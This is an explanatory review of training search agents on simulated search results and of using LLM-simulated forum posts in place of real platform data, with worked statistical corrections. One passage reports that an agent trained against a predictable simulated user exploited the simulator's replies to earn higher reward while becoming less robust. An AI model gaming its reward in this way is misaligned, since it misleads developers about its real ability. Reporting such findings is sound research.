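The Qwen team tested its agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that ask for a table of facts from the real web. The main score is an F1 for individual table cells. Training in fictional worlds raised the score of a 35B agent from 34.0 to 50.3. A 397B agent started much higher and improved less, from 70.1 to 74.0.

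The team also trained the 35B agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the fictional worlds reached 50.3, compared with 45.6 for the one trained with live search.

This doesn't show that invented results are generally better than real ones. The comparison stops after 60 steps, so the second agent might have caught up later. The two agents must also have practised on different questions, because no real page answers questions about fictional worlds. Some of the difference may therefore come from the questions, which the team designed to require several searches.

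The team also instructed the simulator to make the task harder. Its snippets had to "tease information without fully answering", and each page of results had to mix highly relevant items with less relevant ones. The team didn't train a search agent without these instructions, but it did train agents that use other software tools both with and without detailed instructions for the simulator. On the Tool Decathlon tasks, simulation without detailed instructions lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5, while simulation with them raised it to 36.1. The benefit seems to come more from the instructions than from replacing real software with a model.

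### The simulator shapes the agent's habits

Both search agents learned to search less, from about 5 searches per task to about 3.5. But the number of pages opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0 for the agent trained in fictional worlds, and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the agent trained on live search.

Each agent had learned what worked during its training. Real snippets often contain enough to answer a question, so opening the page wastes time. The simulated snippets left out the answer by design, so the agent had to open the page to get it.

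The habit of reading pages helps with WideSearch, where an agent has to fill a whole table. *SearchGym* suggests that learning to open pages also helps with difficult research. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent that received full documents automatically instead of choosing which to open, it scored 35.9% on GAIA instead of 42.7%. But an agent that opens four pages to answer a simple question is slower and more expensive than it needs to be.

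A simulator can also teach agents a bad habit. Kabra and colleagues added conditions to their questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?", expecting the extra difficulty to help. But the agents learned to type the whole question into the search engine instead of breaking it into steps, because an unusual detail was often enough to bring up the right page. This made them worse at real searches.

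*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar problem when a model plays a user instead of a search engine. It compares an agent trained with a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1 to one trained with a more varied simulated user at 1.0. The first agent earned higher rewards in training, but it had learned to exploit the simulator's predictable replies and was less robust. The repetitiveness of model-written text can therefore be a problem even when the text doesn't need to be accurate.

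### How realistic does the practice have to be?

The pages in *PhantomEnvironments* are far less realistic than those in ZeroSearch. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, invents a network of relatives and friends, then fills in a template to make an article about each person. The agent answers questions that involve up to seven relationships, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?"

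Yet four small models became much better at answering real questions after practicing on these pages. Their scores rose to about 1.7 times the original level on three older benchmarks and 2.2 times on three newer or harder ones. The pages had none of the variety of real writing, so the models must have learned something about searching that doesn't depend on that variety.

Training on real pages still has advantages. On the older benchmarks, which use the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as the real training questions, a 3B Qwen agent averaged 56.7 after training on real pages and 52.2 after training on fictional ones. On the newer benchmarks, fictional training was better for the Qwen agents but not for the other agents. Kabra and colleagues didn't test large models or the open web.

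Realism may matter less than consistency. ZeroSearch writes new documents for every query, so two searches can give contradictory facts. *SearchGym* has a model write about 3,600 articles on fictional people, places and organisations in advance, then lets the agent search this fixed collection. The researchers use a link between two articles in a question only if at least five of 15 test queries find the linked article, so every question has an answer the agent can find.

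Their 7B agent averaged 58.56 on the seven sets of questions, compared with 54.64 for ASearcher, an agent trained on the live web. On GAIA it scored 42.7% to ASearcher's 38.8%, a difference of only four questions out of 103. Zhang and colleagues think ZeroSearch is often insufficient for training agents on long, complex tasks. Inconsistency is one likely reason. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnvSimBench* that simulators can lose track of what an agent has changed, so the agent gets the wrong reward.

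*SSRL* has the agent write its own search results during training. When the researchers later replaced these with real results, the average score of a Qwen 7B agent rose from 30.2 to 46.8, so it had learned a skill that worked with a real search engine. But the score of a Llama 8B agent fell from 43.1 to 40.2. *SSRL* suggests that real results may have been too different from the ones this agent was used to writing.

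Other developers prefer to copy the real web. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *LiteResearcher* that simulators such as ZeroSearch "sacrifice page-level fidelity". They instead stored about 32 million real pages, which an agent can search without paying for each query. The agent made 73.2 million requests during training, some to search and some to open pages. If half were searches, those searches would have cost about $183,000 at Google's rate of $5 per 1,000.

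The resulting agent, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 71.3% on GAIA's text questions using live search, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study didn't include the same agent trained on invented pages, so it can't show how much the real pages helped.

Alibaba has also continued to use real search. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company's researchers try out training methods cheaply in a local copy of the environment, then do the final training in the real one because the copy covers less than the real web and leaves a "notable sim-to-real gap".

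### A good training page can still be false

One of ZeroSearch's examples shows how little accuracy the training requires. The 14B simulator had to write useful documents for the question of who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. One document correctly put Tom Dumoulin second, which the simulator could copy from its prompt, but put the winner, Geraint Thomas, third.

An agent that read this page could give the right answer and earn the full reward, even though the page names the wrong person in third place. In another example, the question asked only for the title of Caleb Carr's novel *The Angel of Darkness*. One useful document dates the novel to 1994 and another to 2018, but it came out in 1997.

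Researchers therefore can't use the agent's score to judge whether the simulator's pages resemble Google's. ZeroSearch measures whether an agent finds correct answers on the real web after training. It doesn't check which websites the simulator would list, or how often they would make a particular claim. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the training pages have no real counterparts. When the same team tested models on real search responses, the best scored 37.82 out of 100 for fidelity.

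Even a study of agents' behaviour can reach wrong conclusions if it uses only simulated pages. *DeepStress* (2026) uses them to test how agents respond to unreliable documents, which lets the researchers change one kind of fault at a time. But each search returns a single document, so an agent never has to choose between sources that disagree. The researchers also say their documents may be cleaner and less varied than real results. An agent that does well in these tests may still struggle with ordinary search results.

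## When may simulated results stand in for platform data?

Developers who train an agent on simulated results can check whether the training worked by testing the agent on the real web. Simulation is riskier in research about a forum, because the simulated posts are themselves the evidence and errors in them may go unnoticed unless somebody collects real posts.

### The case for substitution

A model's training text includes far more forum threads than any researcher could read, and a prompt can steer the model towards one group's part of it. Argyle and colleagues tested this in *Out of One, Many* (2023) by giving GPT-3 social and demographic profiles based on thousands of real survey respondents. GPT-3's answers reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. Argyle's team called this property algorithmic fidelity, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require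 a Boundary*, by Wu and colleagues, explains as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within a human group. If a model has this property, prompting it with a description of a community should show how that community talks about a subject.

Later studies give the idea some support. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. In one, Hewitt and colleagues had models predict the results of 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85. In another, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. Both studies concern surveys and experiments, where a researcher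 chooses who answers, so they are only indirect evidence about forums.

Simulation also allows experiments that would be unethical or impossible on a live platform. It can be useful even if it doesn't copy a real place. Wu and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which used a few simple rules to show how neighbourhoods can divide, without reproducing any particular city. A simulated forum might similarly show how a moderation rule could backfire.

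Finally, real data also has faults. Hullman and colleagues point out that many well-known findings from human experiments have failed to replicate, and that small human samples are noisy. To be fair, a simulation should be compared with the data a researcher could actually get.

### Has the model seen the answer?

A model's output may match an old thread because its training text contained that thread. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes the match poor evidence that the model can simulate new threads. Few studies rule it out. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

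Wu and colleagues note that removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still recognise the event. For example, a prompt about "a large forum whose moderators closed their communities over new fees" describes the 2023 Reddit protest without naming it.

One remedy is to test the model on threads from after its training cutoff, as the Collective Turing Test did. Another is to use a model whose developer has published its training text, and search that text for the threads. Hullman and colleagues describe a third approach, from Manning and Horton, which works even if the model has memorised some of the cases. The researcher lists every case the study is about, draws a random sample and checks the model on it. With an archive of 5,000 threads, for example, a check on 200 random ones gives a fair estimate of the error across all 5,000, but doesn't show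 how the model would do on next year's threads.

New threads used for testing may discuss events the model has no information about, so a low score could result from either missing information or poor imitation. A researcher could separate the two by comparing scores on slow-changing subjects, such as knitting, with scores on fast-changing ones.

### Plausible text can support false conclusions

Many researchers validate a simulation by judging whether it looks right. Tomašević and colleagues cite reviews that found most studies relied on "believability" and nearly all reported only one run. Pagan and colleagues call human judgement a low bar, citing a 2025 paper by Larooij and Törnberg, among others.

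According to Wu and colleagues, Larooij and Törnberg also warn that language models may make simulations even harder for social scientists to validate, because nobody can easily inspect why a model produces a given reply. If simulated users quarrel after a rule change, for example, the rule may have caused the quarrel, or the model may be reproducing how online arguments usually go.

Researchers could address these faults in the checking by measuring accuracy instead, but even high accuracy may not be enough. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which Egami and colleagues used model-generated labels that were 90% accurate in a statistical analysis. The resulting estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

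A simulation can match the overall rate and still be wrong about differences between groups if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose complaints make up 30% of posts by both new and old members of a forum, but a model simulates 35% for new members and 25% for old ones. If the two groups post equally often, the simulated overall rate is correct, but the simulation shows a gap of ten percentage points that doesn't exist.

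*Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as an econometric problem and concludes that simulated people can replace real ones only if they reproduce real people's behaviour without measurement error. Hullman and colleagues set a slightly looser condition, that the errors must not change the averages the analysis depends on. But a researcher who could confirm this would already know the real averages and wouldn't need the simulation.

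Simulated results only need to be plausible when nobody will use them to draw conclusions about real people. Trainee moderators, for example, can practise on a believable quarrel even if no real community has had one like it.

### Does success on one topic carry over to another?

A good result on one subject is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that models were best at predicting answers to ordinary opinion surveys and worse at predicting what people would choose in gambles and moral dilemmas. A model may therefore predict what forum users say about risk better than what they would do. Hullman's team reviews a study by Cui and colleagues, who tested models on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in experiments that involved sensitive subjects such as race and gender.

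One response is to check each topic separately and give the model real information about it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that information can matter. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their opinions of universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, before and after reading three Reddit comments about each topic.

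Six models then simulated every participant. Each model received the same comments and a description of the person, including age, education, personality and familiarity with the topic. When the models also received the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias. When they had to infer the starting opinion from the description, all six got the spread of starting opinions wrong, and their final opinions were also biased.

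The researchers removed the demographic details, the personality details or both for three of the models, and this had no consistent effect on accuracy. This is evidence against the common practice of describing a simulated user's age and job and assuming the model will then produce the right opinions.

Even with real starting opinions, the simulations only partly matched people's behavior. GPT-5 Mini missed each person's final opinion by an average of 0.82 points, but its average bias was just 0.01 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but usually by less. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to people's rankings. A real starting opinion also gives the model much of the answer, since many participants didn't change their minds.

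Errors cancelled out across topics as well. For each topic, half the participants saw a statement in favour and half saw one against. After people read the comments on basic income, their average support fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulation, it fell by 0.54 points for those who saw the statement in favour and by only 0.05 for the others. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would miss this gap between the simulated groups.

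Most simulated forums run for several rounds, and the opinions at the end of one round become the starting opinions for the next. Pohl and colleagues therefore warn of "simulation drift", in which a simulation that starts from real opinions moves further from them with every round. They tested only one round, so they predicted drift from their results but did not measure it. It is sensible to start each simulated thread from a real post and real opinions, and to keep it short.

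### Can anyone repeat the result?

A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, so a researcher who reuses a prompt later may get different results. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which this happened with ChatGPT's simulated survey answers. They also describe experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Llama 2 forgave betrayal more readily than people do, while Llama 3 was much more exploitative, so a paper about how "Llama" behaves could be out of date within a year.

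Researchers can make a simulation easier to repeat than a study of a live platform by keeping a copy of an open-weight model and publishing the prompts, settings and outputs. On a live platform, users delete posts and search results change within weeks.

But the best open-weight model on SimBench scored 34.5, compared with 40.8 for the best commercial one. A stored model also falls further behind the platform every month. And a repeatable result can be wrong in the same way every time, so repeating it on the same model doesn't test whether it is true of people.

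### Correcting a large simulation with a small real sample

The hardest objection to answer is that checking a simulation requires the real data the researcher hoped to do without. A partial answer is that a small amount of real data may be enough if the researcher uses it to correct the simulation as well as test it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to older survey methods that combined a carefully chosen human sample with cheap predictions. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) applied it to simulated people and called the result a mixed-subjects design. The starting point is that uncorrected simulated answers can't support conclusions about a population, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026)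 states.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often answers on a forum mention personal experience. This invented example has four steps:

1. The researcher takes 1,000 real questions from the forum and has a model write an answer to each. Of these answers, 10% mention personal experience.
2. The researcher draws another 100 questions at random from the same forum, collects the real answers and has the model answer these questions too.
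3. On these 100 questions, 45% of the real answers mention personal experience, compared with 12% of the simulated ones. The simulation is too low by 33 percentage points.
4. The researcher adds the 33 points to the 10% from the large simulation, which gives a corrected estimate of 43%.

The general formula starts from the real answers instead, but leads to the same place:

corrected estimate = R − λ(S_small − S_large)

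R is the rate in the real answers, S_small is the simulated rate on the same 100 questions, and S_large is the simulated rate on the other 1,000. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 45 − (12 − 10), or 43%. It is slightly lower than the 45% in the real answers because the simulated rate was slightly higher on the 100 questions than on the 1,000, which suggests that those 100 happened to draw more personal stories than usual.

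The correction removes the model's bias on average, however large, but only if both sets of questions come from the same population. It may not apply if the model invents the 1,000 questions, or if the 100 real answers are just the most popular ones. The researcher also can't fine-tune the model on the 100 real answers and then reuse them for the correction, because the model would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

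The correction also applies only to what the researcher measures. Correcting for personal experience, for example, does not correct for tone or factual errors. Rare content is especially difficult. If 1% of real answers report a dangerous side effect, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the researcher then can't tell from the sample that the simulation missed it.

### When do the 100 real answers do just as well alone?

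The 100 real answers already give an unbiased estimate of 45%, with a margin of error of about ten points. The simulation is worth adding only if it makes that margin smaller. Whether it does depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated answers to the same questions. ρ is high if the simulated answers mention experience on the same questions as the real ones.

If the researcher chooses the best value of λ, the combined data is worth as much as this number of real answers:

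effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

Here n is the number of real answers and N is the number of simulated answers in the large set. If ρ is 0, the effective sample size is n, so the simulation adds nothing. The best λ is then also 0, which removes the simulated answers from the formula and gives 45%.

In the example, 12 of the 100 paired simulated answers mention experience. Suppose that for nine of these, the real answer to the same question does too. The correlation is then 0.22, and the effective sample size is about 105, so the 1,100 simulated answers add as much precision as about five more real answers would. With λ fixed at 1, the estimate of 43% would be slightly less precise than the 45% from the real answers alone. The best λ is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 44.4%.

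Even if all 12 matched, the effective sample size would be only 118, because the model mentions experience too rarely to indicate which questions attract it. Homogenisation therefore limits the correction as well as the simulation, since a model that gives the same kind of answer to every question has zero correlation with the real answers. To make 100 real answers as informative as 200, the correlation would need to be about 0.74.

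Gains in real studies have also been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Krsteski and colleagues started with 100 human survey answers and gained up to 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but only to a limit, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

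In small samples, simulation can also make the result slightly worse if the correlation is very weak, below about 0.1. This is because the researcher has to estimate the best λ from the same 100 pairs.

Whether a gain of 5% or 14% is worthwhile depends on how hard real answers are to get. At X's rate of half a cent per post, 14 more real posts cost seven cents. The correction makes more sense when each real answer requires an interview, an expert's judgement or access that the researcher can't extend. A researcher who has plenty of real posts but little time to read them would probably do better to have a model label them and correct the labels in the same way. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains from labelling, because the text contains the information needed for the label.

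### Real forums now contain machine-written posts

All these checks assume that people wrote the platform's posts, which is less and less true. The problem is worst on Quora, although estimates vary. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 2.06% of answers as AI-generated in January 2022, but later as many as 38.95%. Originality.ai, a company with its own detector, reported a much lower figure in *10.9% of Quora Answers are AI-Generated in 2024*. The detectors and samples differed, so neither figure is precise enough to correct a comparison for AI-generated answers.

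Reddit has much less AI-generated text. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 1.31% of comments in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 2.45% in July 2024. In testing, it wrongly flagged 1.70% of human comments, so many of the comments flagged in 2024 may be false positives.

Communities also vary around the average. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The monthly share of machine-written comments reached 8.5% in r/teenagers and 6.3% in r/askscience, but never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics. They counted only long comments that their detector flagged with high confidence, so they probably missed some machine-written text.

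More recent evidence suggests the increase is mainly in posts that start a thread. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared text from before ChatGPT with text from January 2024 to November 2025. The share of machine-written posts rose by two to three percentage points more in communities that give practical advice than in hobby communities. Comments showed no such difference. This method can't detect a rise that affected both kinds of community equally.

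The latest figures come from Pangram, another detector company, and cover April to June 2026. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*, 3% of Reddit texts of 50–250 words and 13% of longer ones were fully AI-generated, while 98% of replies were human-written. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam browsing data suggests* reports that Pangram's data came from what people saw during normal browsing. The figures therefore describe what those people saw better than they describe Reddit as a whole.

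Machine-written posts in the forum data can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Suppose people mention personal experience in 50% of their answers and models do so in 10%. If a quarter of a forum's answers are machine-written, the forum's overall rate is 40%. A simulation at 10% then looks 30 points too low, but it is 40 points below the rate for people. The small real sample in a mixed-subjects design has the same problem, because it corrects the simulation towards the combined rate for people and models.

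A study of what people think should exclude machine-written answers, while a study of what visitors to Quora read should include them. Ibrahim and Zaki note that detectors of machine-written text are biased against people writing in a second language, so a filter could remove some of the people whose views the researcher wants. It might also remove people who happen to write like a chatbot, which would exaggerate the difference between real and simulated text. The safest course is to report the comparison both with and without the flagged posts.

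The amount of AI-generated text in real search results depends on which sites appear. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that in August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the web's most-linked sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least-linked sites. The overall share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. A researcher who compares a new simulation with results saved two years ago may therefore be measuring changes in the web as well as errors in the simulation.

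### Which checks does each use need?

Wu and colleagues recommend matching the strength of a claim to what the simulation has been shown to reproduce. A simulation that gets the average right but shows too little variety may still reveal a general pattern, such as newcomers being more critical than regulars, but it can't support exact percentages or an explanation of why one simulated user changed sides. The same applies to more ordinary uses.

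**Drafting search terms** needs the least checking. A model can suggest words people might use for a medicine's side effects, and the researcher can try each one on the real platform, where a bad suggestion wastes one search. Missing terms are harder to notice, so the researcher should also look for them in some real posts.

**Testing a coding scheme**, the categories and rules for sorting posts, on simulated posts is also fairly safe. Simulated posts can show that two categories overlap or that the software fails on an empty message. But they are often tidier than real ones, and categories that suit them may not suit the forum, as the Quora test showed. Before using the scheme, the researcher should have two people try it on a sample of real posts.

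**Piloting** means trying out a study cheaply to decide which version to run with people. Models' tendency to find effects that people don't show is a serious problem here. In Cui and colleagues' test, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas for reducing abuse would really work. At those rates, about eight of the ten would pass the simulation, but so would 75 of the other 90. Only about one in ten of the ideas that passed would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

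That is close to a worst case, because the two rates are the highest among the models and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. The size of a simulated effect may also help rank the ideas. But a pilot can only suggest what to test next. The researcher should test the chosen version with real people, along with one or two rejected versions to check whether the simulation is leading them to discard good ideas. They should also report how many versions they simulated.

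**Estimating what people say**, such as the share of patients who complain about a medicine, requires a random sample of real posts on the same topic and from the same period. The researcher should use this sample to correct each simulated figure separately, check the spread of opinions as well as the average, and publish the estimate from the real posts alone beside the corrected one. If the two estimates are equally precise, the simulation was unnecessary. Without real posts, the researcher should describe the result as a guess.

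**Claims about what a platform shows** require the platform's own results. Correcting simulated results can't make an invented thread real or reveal which page a search engine ranked first. The researcher has to save the real pages, record the date, place and account settings, and repeat the search to see how much the results vary. A simulation can help the researcher decide which searches to run, but it shouldn't supply any of the results.
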